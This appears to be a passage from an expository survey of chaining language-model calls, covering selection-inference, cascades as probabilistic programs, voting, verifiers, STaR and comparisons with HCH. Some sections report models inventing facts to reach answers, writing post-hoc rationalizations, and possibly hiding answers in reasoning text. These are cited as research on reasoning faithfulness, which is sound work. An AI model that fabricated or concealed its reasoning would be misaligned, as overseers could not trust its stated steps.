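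The design ensures that a trace is connected, apart from the occasional badly formatted selection, and that the halter picks its answer from the last inference. It doesn't ensure that an inference is true or even follows from its selection. For example, one of the ten ProofWriter traces that the value function rated highest relies on the rule that if something is green and needs the mouse, the mouse eats the cow. The selection model picked the facts that the dog is green and that the bald eagle needs the mouse. Other rules on the list imply that the bald eagle is green, but the trace doesn't show this. The inference model still concluded that the mouse eats the cow, and the final answer was right.

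The halter can also pick the right option before the reasoning is finished. One question was which group of animals is well adapted to living in a forest. The trace stopped at the conclusion that deer and squirrels adapt to their environment. The halter chose "squirrel, deer, woodpecker", the only option that included either animal, although the trace had not mentioned forests or woodpeckers.

A reader also can't see why the selection model chose its facts. In one bAbI puzzle, two rhinos are white and one is green, and the model has to give the color of a fourth. It selected the green rhino and answered "green". Creswell and colleagues present the trace as a strength, because a person can see which fact the answer rests on and decide whether to trust it. But the trace doesn't show why the model passed over the two white rhinos. The selection model might be biased toward one answer and choose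 facts that lead to it, and every step would still look reasonable.

Even so, the inference call can't aim for an answer to a question it hasn't seen. Creswell and Shanahan criticize chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting for lacking this protection. They add that a model using either method can support its answer with its own "knowledge", which may be false. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) found evidence for this criticism in *LAMBADA*, a paper unrelated to the last-word test of that name. They checked 50 chains of thought in which PaLM had correctly judged five-step ProofWriter statements, and only 28% of the proofs were correct. Most of the facts and rules PaLM made up were shortcuts to the right answer.

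### What it costs

The restriction did not reduce accuracy much. Creswell and Shanahan compared their full system with a model that has the question in its input, writes the whole proof at once, and uses the same kind of halter and search. Selection-inference scored higher on ProofWriter (88.1% against 85.4%) and about the same on science questions with only relevant facts (83.2% against 82.9%). With irrelevant facts added, it scored lower (72.9% against 76.2%), but the other model's output contained made-up facts on 40% of those problems.

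A more serious limit is that the list must contain everything needed to answer the question. Few real questions come with such a list, and both papers leave finding the facts to future work.

The method also uses many model calls, and its search often makes no progress. Kazemi and colleagues ran selection-inference with PaLM, a far larger model, and found that each inference was less likely to succeed than the one before, as the list grew and allowed more possible selections. When the method failed to find a proof that existed, all five inferences were different in only 29% of cases and identical in 7%.

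Their own method works backward from the statement to be proved. To show that Fiona is white, it would look for a rule that ends in "white" and then try to prove the rule's conditions, that she is kind and red. On five-step problems it needed 11.8 times fewer model calls than selection-inference.

### Later versions

Later methods also limit what each step can see. Factored decomposition, from 2023, answers each subquestion in its own context. Other researchers have tried to cut the direct link between the question and the answer in models that write ordinary chains of thought, without requiring a list of facts.

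Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained a model to read a question, write out its reasoning, and then answer from the reasoning alone. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K from 19.6% to 57.1%. With similar training, but with the question still visible when it answered, the model scored 63.3%. The gap was larger on MMLU, where the model scored 55.5% without the question and 68.7% with it, and close to zero on two other datasets.

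Since the model sees the question while it reasons, it could in principle work out the answer silently and encode it in the text. Viteri and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because training penalized text that the original model would not have written. The reasoning also helped other models predict the answers, including GPT-2, which is too weak to decode anything sophisticated.

Two studies from 2026 block the direct path from the prompt to the answer inside the network. A transformer uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens, and researchers can switch off attention between particular tokens. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes doing this during reinforcement learning so that training does not strengthen the direct path.

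*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) first trained models to follow the chain they were given, even when it led to a different answer or the question contained a misleading hint. It then blocked the model from attending to the question whenever it produced an answer. On tests of whether the answer depends on the chain, this method scored on average 37% better than the best alternatives, with similar accuracy.

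Information about the question can still get through, because the network computed its internal states for the chain's tokens while the question was visible. Wang and colleagues count this as influence through the chain, and when they deleted the question entirely, accuracy and faithfulness were both worse. But a person reading the chain can't see what those states contain. In selection-inference, only text passes from one call to the next.

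## Language model cascades: composed calls as a probabilistic program

By the summer of 2022, researchers were arranging model calls in many different ways, and each method had its own vocabulary. In *Language Model Cascades*, Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed a single way to describe most of them, as probabilistic programs in which the random values are pieces of text.

### Sample, observe, infer

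A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also sample and observe. Sampling means drawing a value at random from a distribution, and observing means declaring that a value turned out a certain way.

This example, adapted from *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026), shows what observing does. A program flips two fair coins, X and Y, and sets Z to true if at least one lands heads. It has four equally likely runs, and X is heads in two of them. Adding a line that observes Z to be true rules out the run with two tails. The other three runs are still equally likely, and X is heads in two of them. The probability that X is heads therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the program does not observe X itself.

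Working out these revised probabilities is called inference, and the revised distribution is called the posterior. The simplest method is rejection sampling. A computer runs the program 1,000 times, discards the roughly 250 runs in which Z is false, and counts how often X is heads in the rest. This becomes impractical when the observation is rare, because almost every run is discarded, and statisticians have developed many methods that waste fewer runs. Switching inference methods doesn't change the program.

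### Variables that hold text

A call to a language model already samples, since it draws a continuation at random given its context. Dohan and colleagues therefore let calls take the place of the coin flips, and they named the result a language model cascade. In simplified notation, a chain of thought is a program of two lines:

```
thought = sample(model, question)
answer  = sample(model, question, thought)
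```

The brackets list what each call can see. In practice a model usually writes the thought and the answer in one call, but the mathematics is the same, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts. With *Q* for the question, *T* for the thought and *A* for the answer, the probability of an answer is a sum over every thought that could lead to it:

$$p(A \mid Q)=\sum_T p(A \mid Q,T)\,p(T \mid Q)$$

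The cafeteria in the example has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Suppose the model could write only three thoughts, with the invented probabilities below, and each thought always leads to the answer beside it.

| Thought | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads 20 as 2, so 23 − 2 = 21 and 21 + 6 = 27 | 0.40 | 27 |
| 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 | 0.35 | 9 |
| 23 + 6 = 29 and 29 − 20 = 9 | 0.25 | 9 |

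The most likely thought gives 27, which is wrong. Summing over the thoughts gives 9 a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 and 27 a probability of 0.40. Two sound thoughts lead to 9, but each is less likely than the one that leads to 27.

This sum has too many terms to compute for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible thoughts of 100 tokens. Dohan and colleagues point out that the usual shortcut was to search for the most likely thought and ignore the rest, which gives the wrong answer in this example.

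### Voting as an approximate sum

Sampling gives a better approximation. In the apple example, if the model writes 40 thoughts at random, about 24 should end in 9 and 16 in 27, and a program can return the more common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method four months before the cascades paper. One random thought gives the right answer, 9, 60% of the time. A majority vote of five is right 68% of the time, and in a vote of 40, the right answer gets more than half the votes about 87% of the time.

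Wang and colleagues used the same eight worked examples as Wei and colleagues and compared one greedy chain with a vote among 40 sampled chains. These are the scores on the GSM8K word problems:

| Model | One greedy chain | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Codex | 60.1% | 78.0% |

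In one problem, Henry stops after 20 miles of a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. PaLM's greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

Variety among the chains seems to matter. Shuffling the examples in the prompt 40 times and taking one greedy chain from each order raised LaMDA only to 19.2%. When the chains contained only equations, which leave little room for variety, voting added just 1.5 points. Voting also recovered some of the accuracy that chains of thought lose outside math. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with one chain and 88.4% with a vote among chains.

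Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability of its chain. With PaLM on GSM8K, raw probabilities gave 59.9% and probabilities adjusted for length gave 74.1%, no better than the plain vote. Judging by the formula, this is because likely chains already turn up more often in the sample, so weighting them by probability counts that probability twice. Raw probabilities also favor short chains. The adjusted probabilities were all close together, so they did not distinguish the model's right solutions from its wrong ones.

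More votes bring the result closer to the answer the model reaches most often, right or wrong. If the model misread 20 as 2 with probability 0.55, a bigger sample would only make the wrong answer, 27, more likely to win. The method also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, since two essays are rarely identical. Within those limits, a split vote is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, because on GSM8K answers were right more often when more of the 40 chains agreed.

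However, voting makes the reasoning harder to supervise, because the answer 9 is chosen by counting votes, and the chains that reached it may disagree about how to get there.

### Observing a verdict

Voting uses only sampling, but a probabilistic program can also condition on observations. With a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is sound, the program samples a thought and then a verdict on it, and conditions on the verdict being "correct".

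Suppose a verifier gives the misreading in the apple example a 0.1 chance of being correct and each of the two sound thoughts a 0.8 chance. Multiplying these chances by the original probabilities gives 0.04, 0.28 and 0.20, which add up to 0.52. The probability of 9 rises from 0.60 to 0.48 / 0.52, or about 0.92.

Dohan and colleagues extend this to a chain of *N* thoughts with a verdict *V* on each:

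$$p(A \mid Q, V_{1:N}=1)\;\propto\;\sum_{T_{1:N}}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(T_t \mid T_{1:t-1},Q)\;p(V_t=1 \mid T_{1:t},Q)\right]p(A \mid T_{1:N},Q)$$

A chain's weight is the product, over all its steps, of the probability that the model writes the step and the probability that the verifier approves it. A single step with a very low probability of approval therefore brings the weight of the whole chain close to zero. The verdict can also be a sentence. For example, a program can have the model critique its own reasoning and then condition on the critique being "The reasoning and solution are correct."

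The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues used on GSM8K in 2021 was cruder than this formula. It scored 100 solutions to each problem and picked the best, which let a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperform a fine-tuned model of 175 billion. But they had labeled the training solutions by their final answers alone, so a solution with faulty reasoning and a lucky answer counted as correct. A high score therefore meant that a solution resembled others with correct final answers, which is weaker than the validity in the formula.

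A large model checked by a small verifier did much better than a small model checked by a large verifier, which suggested to Cobbe and colleagues that the verifier relied on fairly coarse cues. With the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to 400 and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer also helped. It worked best to use the top three to five out of 100 solutions, and about the top 30 out of 3,200.

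### Filling in missing thoughts

So far the model has stayed fixed, but the same formula also describes a way to train it. Many datasets pair questions with answers, but few include the reasoning in between. In a probabilistic program, that reasoning, or thought, is a hidden variable. Statisticians often handle hidden variables with expectation-maximization, which alternates between filling in the missing values using the current model and refitting the model to the completed data.

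Dohan and colleagues read *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) as an approximate version of this. Zelikman's team started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and about ten worked examples. The model wrote a chain for each training question, and the team kept the chains that ended in the right answer. They fine-tuned the original model on those chains, had the improved model write new ones, and repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

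In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it keeps getting wrong. For those, Zelikman and colleagues put the right answer in the prompt and asked for reasoning that led to it. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model then explains why groceries go in a cart. In terms of the formula, it samples a thought given both the question and the answer, *p*(*T* | *Q*, *A*), roughly as expectation-maximization requires.

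| GPT-J | Commonsense questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with chains | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR, with reasoning from known answers | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, which has about 30 times as many parameters as GPT-J, scored 73.0% on the commonsense questions after fine-tuning on the answers. Reasoning from known answers helped most early in training. One round of training with it raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%.

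The probabilistic reading fits STaR only loosely. Dohan and colleagues describe STaR's first step as sampling until a chain reaches the right answer, but Zelikman and colleagues generated one chain per question by greedy decoding in each round. When they sampled more freely, the model reached more right answers by wrong reasoning, and training on those chains made it worse. Checking only the answer can't remove such chains, and they are common where guessing is easy. On commonsense questions with five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time.

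Zelikman and colleagues had the model write some chains with the known answer in the prompt, then removed the answer from the prompt before adding those chains to the training set. The model thus learned to write them as if it had reasoned its way to the answer without seeing it. The chains for commonsense questions were often coherent, but some contained only statements related to the topic, and others included the claim that the question implied the answer, with no explanation.

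Zelikman and colleagues also noted that STaR resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Developers of reasoning models later used this kind of reinforcement learning on a far larger scale.

### Loops and tools

The number of steps in a program can also be random. Dohan and colleagues wrote selection-inference as a loop of up to five rounds, each ending with a call that samples "yes" or "no" to whether to stop. Creswell and Shanahan's halter, published a month later, also determines when to stop.

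Because the program lists the inputs to each call, it also shows a difference from the original method. After the loop, Dohan and colleagues sample the answer from a call that takes both the question and the conclusions as input. The model can therefore answer from the question alone. Creswell and colleagues had prevented this by taking the last conclusion as the answer.

The program treats an external tool, such as a calculator, as an ordinary function. It runs the tool between two samples and adds the result to the context of the next call. Cobbe and colleagues had already used a calculator within a single call. When their model wrote a calculation between special markers, software computed the result and wrote it in place of the model's next tokens.

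### Twenty Questions

The cascades paper reports one experiment, a game of Twenty Questions in which LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, played both sides. "Alice" knew a secret concept, and "Bob" could ask up to ten questions, rather than twenty, each starting with "Is the concept". The program ordered the calls, gave each player only its own instructions and the shared conversation, and replaced the secret word whenever Alice revealed it. If Bob wrote something that wasn't a question, the program discarded the game.

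Dohan and colleagues ran 50 games per concept and report that the model solved 29% of the tasks. Their appendix lists 11 of 40 concepts as solved, or 27.5%. The model solved "apple", "cow" and "shoes" but not "cosmic crisp apple" or "perspicacious". The scoring was generous, since a game counted as a win if the secret word appeared anywhere in a question from Bob. In the sample game for "love", Bob ruled out vegetables, minerals, animals and instruments, then won by asking whether the concept was an abstract one such as love or happiness.

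Dohan and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which the program conditions on Bob winning as early as possible and infers which questions he should have asked, but they didn't try it. They used simple rejection sampling, generating complete games and discarding the malformed ones. They didn't compare this with any other method, so the experiment shows only that such a program runs.

*Language Model Cascades* was a position paper for a workshop. It evaluated no inference method beyond rejection sampling, though its project page mentions more powerful ones, and it identified efficient inference as the core technical challenge. One idea for future work was to train a model to fill in blanks, so that the model could guess an unknown thought from the text on both sides of it.

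### Composition without inference

Much of the software that followed composes model calls without doing probabilistic inference. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Ought, lists the cascades paper alongside tools such as LangChain and Dust, which help developers connect model calls to one another and to other software. Ought's own tool, ICE, records every call in a program so that a developer can look for the one that went wrong. One program had to describe the placebo used in a medical trial by finding the relevant section of a paper and answering from it. The team raised its accuracy from 25% to 65% by inspecting failures and rewriting the steps responsible by hand, without conditioning on observations or inferring a posterior.

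New programming languages also focused on convenience and cost. *Prompting Is Programming* (2022) introduced LMQL, a query language that expresses elaborate prompting techniques in short programs and cuts their cost by up to 80%. Dohan and colleagues had hoped for general procedures that would choose prompts based on the whole program's performance. *DSPy* (2023) provided something close to this without treating the text as a random variable. A developer declares each step's inputs and outputs, and a compiler searches for prompts that improve the whole pipeline. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), software around the model makes the user's prompt part of a Python environment. The model writes code that examines and transforms parts of the prompt and can make further model calls in a loop. This gives the model the flexible control flow of a cascade, but the code doesn't weigh possible runs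 against one another.

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) also called a paper *Language Model Cascades*, but they use the term for a way to save money. A small model answers first, and a rule passes the question to a larger model if the small one seems unsure. If the small model costs 1 unit per question, the large one costs 20, and a quarter of questions go on to the large model, the average cost is 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6 units, compared with 20 for using the large model alone. Gupta and colleagues cite Dohan and colleagues as an example of cascades in language processing, but the two ideas have little in common beyond the use of several calls.

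### Inference over partial texts

Fewer researchers worked on the inference problem. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied inference to the tokens within a single text. In one of their examples, a model has to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Simply blocking every token that would break the rule fails when the model starts "mortgage", because it can't finish the word after "mortg".

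Blocking tokens that would break a rule gives a different distribution from observing that the finished text satisfies the rule. Suppose the model is equally likely to begin with word A or word B, and the continuation satisfies the rule 1% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. With token blocking, the model still begins with A half the time. Observing that the finished text satisfies the rule reduces the probability of A to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.25), or about 2%.

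Sequential Monte Carlo approximates this posterior by developing many partial texts, called particles, in parallel. In each round it extends every particle, lowers the weight of those that fit the rule poorly, and replaces the worst with copies of the best. Searching for the single most probable text would be a mistake here, as it was with the apples. Lew and colleagues found that such a search ended in "The Fed says no", which has a probability of only about 1 in 125,000 under the model, because each individual longer ending is even less likely.

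The method requires someone to write a suitable program for each task, and Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Steering Language Models*, handed that job to a model. GPT-4o reads the task and writes a program in the language that Lew and colleagues built. Up to 32 copies of Llama 3.2, a model with only 1 billion parameters, then produce the text under its control. The tasks included writing a sentence with an exact number of characters or with given words in given positions. These are the shares of outputs that met all the requirements:

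| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 alone | 4% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% |
| GPT-4o's program, rejection sampling | 11% | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o's program, sequential Monte Carlo | 81% | 88% | 42% |
| o1, a reasoning model | 95% | 99% | 82% |

Rejection sampling, the only method in the cascades paper, did poorly on sentences because Llama almost never produces a valid one by chance. The better methods produced less readable sentences. Another model rated those from sequential Monte Carlo 5.7 out of 10 for coherence, while GPT-4o's scored 9.1 but mostly broke the rules. GPT-4o also had help from inference programs in its prompt, which people had written for other tasks.

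A model can also write an inference program for a statistical problem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to Python, determined that it couldn't calculate a posterior exactly and wrote a program to approximate it. The program sampled the unknown quantities in the right order, weighted each sample by how well it explained the data, and came very close to the correct distribution.

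Garg and colleagues draw extra samples from code that a model has already written. A model asked to add the smallest positive even number and the smallest prime might write `0 + 2`. Their method treats the 0 as a random variable, using the probabilities the model assigned to other digits at that point, and can draw `2 + 2` without another call. This raised accuracy by up to 7% on three tests, including GSM8K. The method ignores how a different digit would have changed the rest of the code.

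### Weighing whole runs

*PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026), the work closest to the original proposal, presents a language for programs that chain calls to models and tools. Each model call is a sample, and a command named `factor` raises or lowers the weight of the current run. A developer can switch between majority voting, sequential Monte Carlo and importance sampling, which weights complete runs, without changing the program. Mandel and colleagues argue that existing prompt languages make calls easy to compose but don't help track uncertainty from one call to the next.

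In one example, a model first writes a plan and then a Python function for the *n*th centered hexagonal number. Another call judges the plan, and a standard tool checks the code for errors and bad style. Four of five runs produced the wrong formula 1 + 3*n*(*n* + 1), one of them in a different form, and the fifth produced the correct 1 + 3*n*(*n* − 1). A majority vote would have picked a wrong function, but weighting the runs gave the correct one a probability of 0.99988.

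That figure doesn't show that the answer is correct, because it only compares the five runs with one another. The weights would have added up to 1 even if every run had been wrong. Neither check ran the code, which would have exposed the error, since the problem stated that the tenth number is 271 and the wrong formula gives 331. Mandel and colleagues avoid the word "verifier" for such checks because it suggests that passing them proves an answer correct.

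## How far composed model calls resemble HCH

A cascade is a program, so it can call itself. A cascade that splits a question, calls itself on each part and combines the answers looks a lot like HCH, which Christiano defined in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post he wrote in January 2016 and reposted on LessWrong in 2018.

### Hugh and his copies

The post calls the person Hugh. His machine answers any question exactly as he would with access to the machine, so he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

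Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of 351 × 5019. Hugh could ask for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add the three answers to get 1,761,669. The copy that receives 300 × 5019 could ask for 3 × 5019 and put two zeros on the end.

The definition doesn't guarantee that this process stops, which happens only if some copy answers without asking anyone. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, every copy does the same and no copy does any work. Readers of the post suggested that Hugh should answer whatever he can and otherwise ask only questions smaller than his own. He could also include a record of how the question reached him, so that a copy would notice if the question was going in a circle.

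If a chain of questions can loop back to an earlier question, more than one machine may fit the definition. One reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. A machine that always gave this answer would fit, because Hugh would give the same answer after consulting it. Christiano agreed that the definition allows several solutions in such cases, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

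The same reader asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that if the copies could pass one another references to data, the tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. He said that most people were less optimistic. The reader doubted Christiano's guess because one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus.

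In the original definition, a copy gives one answer and Hugh can't question it further. People now call this weak HCH, according to *Epistemology of HCH*. Strong HCH, a later version, adds conversation and references. If a copy reports that a bridge will cost 40 million without naming the currency, Hugh can ask the copy which one it meant. He can also give a second copy a reference to the first, so the second can question it directly.

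References can also point to data. In weak HCH, nobody can handle a question too long to read in the time allowed, so the tree can't sort a list of a million items. In strong HCH, Hugh might receive the first few sentences of a book and a pointer to the rest, which he can open or pass along without reading.

### The same program with a model in it

Here is weak HCH as a recursive program, followed by a recursive cascade:

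```
def hch(question):
    subquestions = hugh_splits(question)
    answers = [hch(q) for q in subquestions]
    return hugh_answers(question, subquestions, answers)

def cascade(question, depth):
    subquestions = []
    if depth > 0:
        subquestions = sample(model, "Split this:", question)
    answers = [cascade(q, depth - 1) for q in subquestions]
    return sample(model, question, subquestions, answers)
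```

The first program simplifies HCH a little, because in HCH Hugh may read one answer before he thinks of the next question. The second follows Ought's *Recursive amplification*, part of a tutorial on programming with model calls. At depth 0 the model answers directly, at depth 1 it answers subquestions first, and at depth 2 the subquestions have their own subquestions. The prompt in *Asking subquestions*, from the same tutorial, specifies two to five subquestions. If the model writes five each time, a tree of depth 2 has 31 questions. Answering them takes 31 calls and splitting six of them takes another six, for a total of 37.

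The parts correspond as follows:

| Part | HCH | Recursive cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A copy of Hugh | One call that splits the question and one that answers it |
| Subquestion | Anything Hugh decides to ask | Text sampled from the model |
| Context | The question and the answers received so far | A prompt with the question, the subquestions and their answers |
| Budget | Usually a time limit for each copy, with no limit on the number of copies | A maximum depth and a maximum length for each call |
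| Stopping rule | A copy answers without asking anything | The depth counter reaches zero, or the model lists no subquestions |

Ought also describes a budget that counts calls instead of levels. Each node gives part of its budget to each subquestion and gets back any unused calls, so it can allot more calls to the hard parts. With an unlimited budget, the program becomes HCH.

Most of the methods from 2022 have simpler structures than HCH. A chain of thought is a single node that writes out its reasoning in one context. Least-to-most prompting works through a list of subquestions in order, and each call receives all the earlier answers. Selection-inference is a sequence of calls, each of which receives only part of the information. Factored question answering, which gives each subquestion its own context, is a tree, though often only one level deep. Decomposed prompting goes deeper when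 it reverses a list by calling itself on each half. None of these methods lets one call hold a conversation with another, so the closest comparison is with weak HCH.

Even a deep tree of model calls would differ from HCH, because each copy of Hugh does what a particular person would do after consulting the machine, while a language model continues a text. Christiano's post describes a version that someone could build, in which a learning algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. Building it would require records of people consulting such a machine, and GPT-3 and PaLM were not trained on any. Whether people can trust a model to act as Hugh would is an open question.

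The other differences are depth and training. HCH has no bottom level, while cascades rarely go beyond two or three levels. Iterated amplification trains the model on the tree's answers, whereas running a cascade leaves its model unchanged. STaR does train a model on its own chains of thought, but the model still has to write out a chain after training.

### Who made the comparison

People tried amplification by prompting soon after GPT-3 came out in 2020. One LessWrong user, working in the text adventure game AI Dungeon, got GPT-3 to explain how to add up a list recursively, then opened two copies of the game and carried text between them by hand. One copy returned the first item of the list, and the other kept a running total. GPT-3 struggled with larger sums, and the full run needed two retries. The user called the idea unoriginal and the result a toy example, but the experiment had the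 essential parts of a recursive cascade.

Dohan and colleagues do not mention HCH in their paper on cascades, though the two ideas are related. Their programs can be recursive, they cite *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report Christiano co-wrote, and they thank Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought.

Ought made the connection explicit. It had started its work on factored cognition, with people answering the subquestions, because it saw this as a central component of Christiano's approach to alignment. In September 2022, it released its tool ICE (the Interactive Composition Explorer) and the Factored Cognition Primer, the tutorial whose "Amplification" chapter contains the recursive program above.

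The placebo program that Reppert and colleagues improved with ICE was one of several for answering questions about scientific papers, mostly medical trials. Their baseline picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and had a model answer from it. These are the scores before and after they reworked the failing steps, on papers they had held back:

| Question | Baseline | After iteration |
|---|---|---|
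| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups were in each experiment? | 55% | 86% |
| How many participants kept to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Most of the gains came from using the whole paper. For the first question, the final program asked about the placebo in every paragraph and combined the answers. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on this question, so the decomposition added little. The same search scored 10% at describing the placebo, although that test covered only 20 trials.

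In HCH, Hugh decides at every node how to split his question. In this work, the developers designed almost all of the splits, and the model made only occasional choices.

### Twenty steps at 95%

If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets 20 steps in a row right 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36%. An experiment on EleutherAI's blog, also called *Factored Cognition*, measured this kind of decline in GPT-3. When the model worked through nested arithmetic problems in several steps, it got 66% right at the first level of nesting, 39% at the second and 17% at the third. When it answered directly, it got only 15%, 4% and 2% right, so working in steps helped even though errors accumulated.

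Voting can correct many of these errors. Suppose the program makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer. The step succeeds if at least two attempts are right, which happens with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 99.3%. All 20 steps then succeed about 86% of the time. Voting after each step matters because if the program made three complete runs and compared only the final answers, at least two would be right just 29% of the time.

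Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) pushed this idea as far as they could in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that wrote all the moves in one response had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

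Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call for every move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned one move and the new position. The program kept sampling until one answer had *k* more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all its errors are the same wrong answer, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is:

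$$P=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly the rate measured in short responses, accepting the first answer (*k* = 1) gives practically no chance of finishing a million moves correctly. Requiring a two-vote lead raises the chance to 35%, and a three-vote lead raises it to 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

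They chose a lead of three and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. With voting, it made every move correctly. They also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Such responses tended to come from confused reasoning, and discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

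A person had supplied the strategy and defined what counted as a step, and a few lines of code would solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test execution alone. Their program is a chain of calls in which each call passes the position to the next, and no call delegates a question. It shows that a long computation can be built from unreliable calls, but it doesn't test whether a model can split up a problem well.

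### Errors that every copy makes

The calculations behind voting assume that errors are random, which seems about right for the Towers of Hanoi. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that models' failures on a version with relabeled disks fitted a pattern of small random errors that accumulate.

But voting makes matters worse on a step where a model usually gives the same wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, where a player swaps two blocks of pieces along a row. Like Meyerson and colleagues, they put the strategy in the prompt, used each call to choose one move, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 pieces on each side and 16% of the time with 12, although the larger puzzle takes only 168 moves. It made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than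 half the time on a few.

The hard moves differed considerably between models, so a mixture of models might get past them. Shared errors are a problem for HCH too, since every node is a copy of the same person, Hugh. Asking more copies doesn't help with a question he reliably gets wrong.

Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving each call more to do. If the first votes on a move disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and each plan counts as a vote. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. This raised the score to 100% with 11 pieces and 56% with 12, and it reached 76% with 13. Breaking the task into the smallest steps had removed context that the model needed to notice its mistakes.

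### Calling the model on parts of its own prompt

In *Recursive Language Models*, the models choose how to split up a task themselves, which brings them closer to HCH. The top-level model's context holds only the prompt's length and a short excerpt, so the model has to write code to read the rest or pass it to other model calls. The variable that stores the prompt works much like a pointer in strong HCH.

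With a maximum depth of 1, the further calls are ordinary model calls. At greater depths they can run code and make calls themselves. The researchers compared depths on a set of 20 tasks in which the answer depends on almost every pair of entries in a long list. These are the scores out of 100 (F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong items):

| Setup | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the prompt directly | 0.1 | 0.1 |
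| Code, but no further calls | 43.9 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 58.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 76.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5, which passed its further calls to the smaller GPT-5 mini, generally improved with depth. But on questions about large collections of code, its score rose to 66% at depth 2 and then fell to 58% at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, did not keep improving with depth. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and more levels meant more places for a call to fail.

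How the model split the problems also mattered. On a test of long chains of dependent problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% by itself, 50.6% with recursion, and 65.6% when the prompt also contained hints on how to break the problems up. On the test's math problems, recursion without hints lowered the score from 26% to 5.6%.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated some of the experiments with two other open-weight models and found that a second level never helped. DeepSeek v3.2 found a phrase hidden in a long text every time when it read the text directly, but 85% of the time at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. Each question took nearly six minutes at depth 2 instead of four seconds. When it had to find the "magic numbers" mentioned in one text, the model at depth 2 instead listed those of nuclear physics, such as 2, 8 and 20. Each condition had only 20 questions and one run, so small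 differences mean little.

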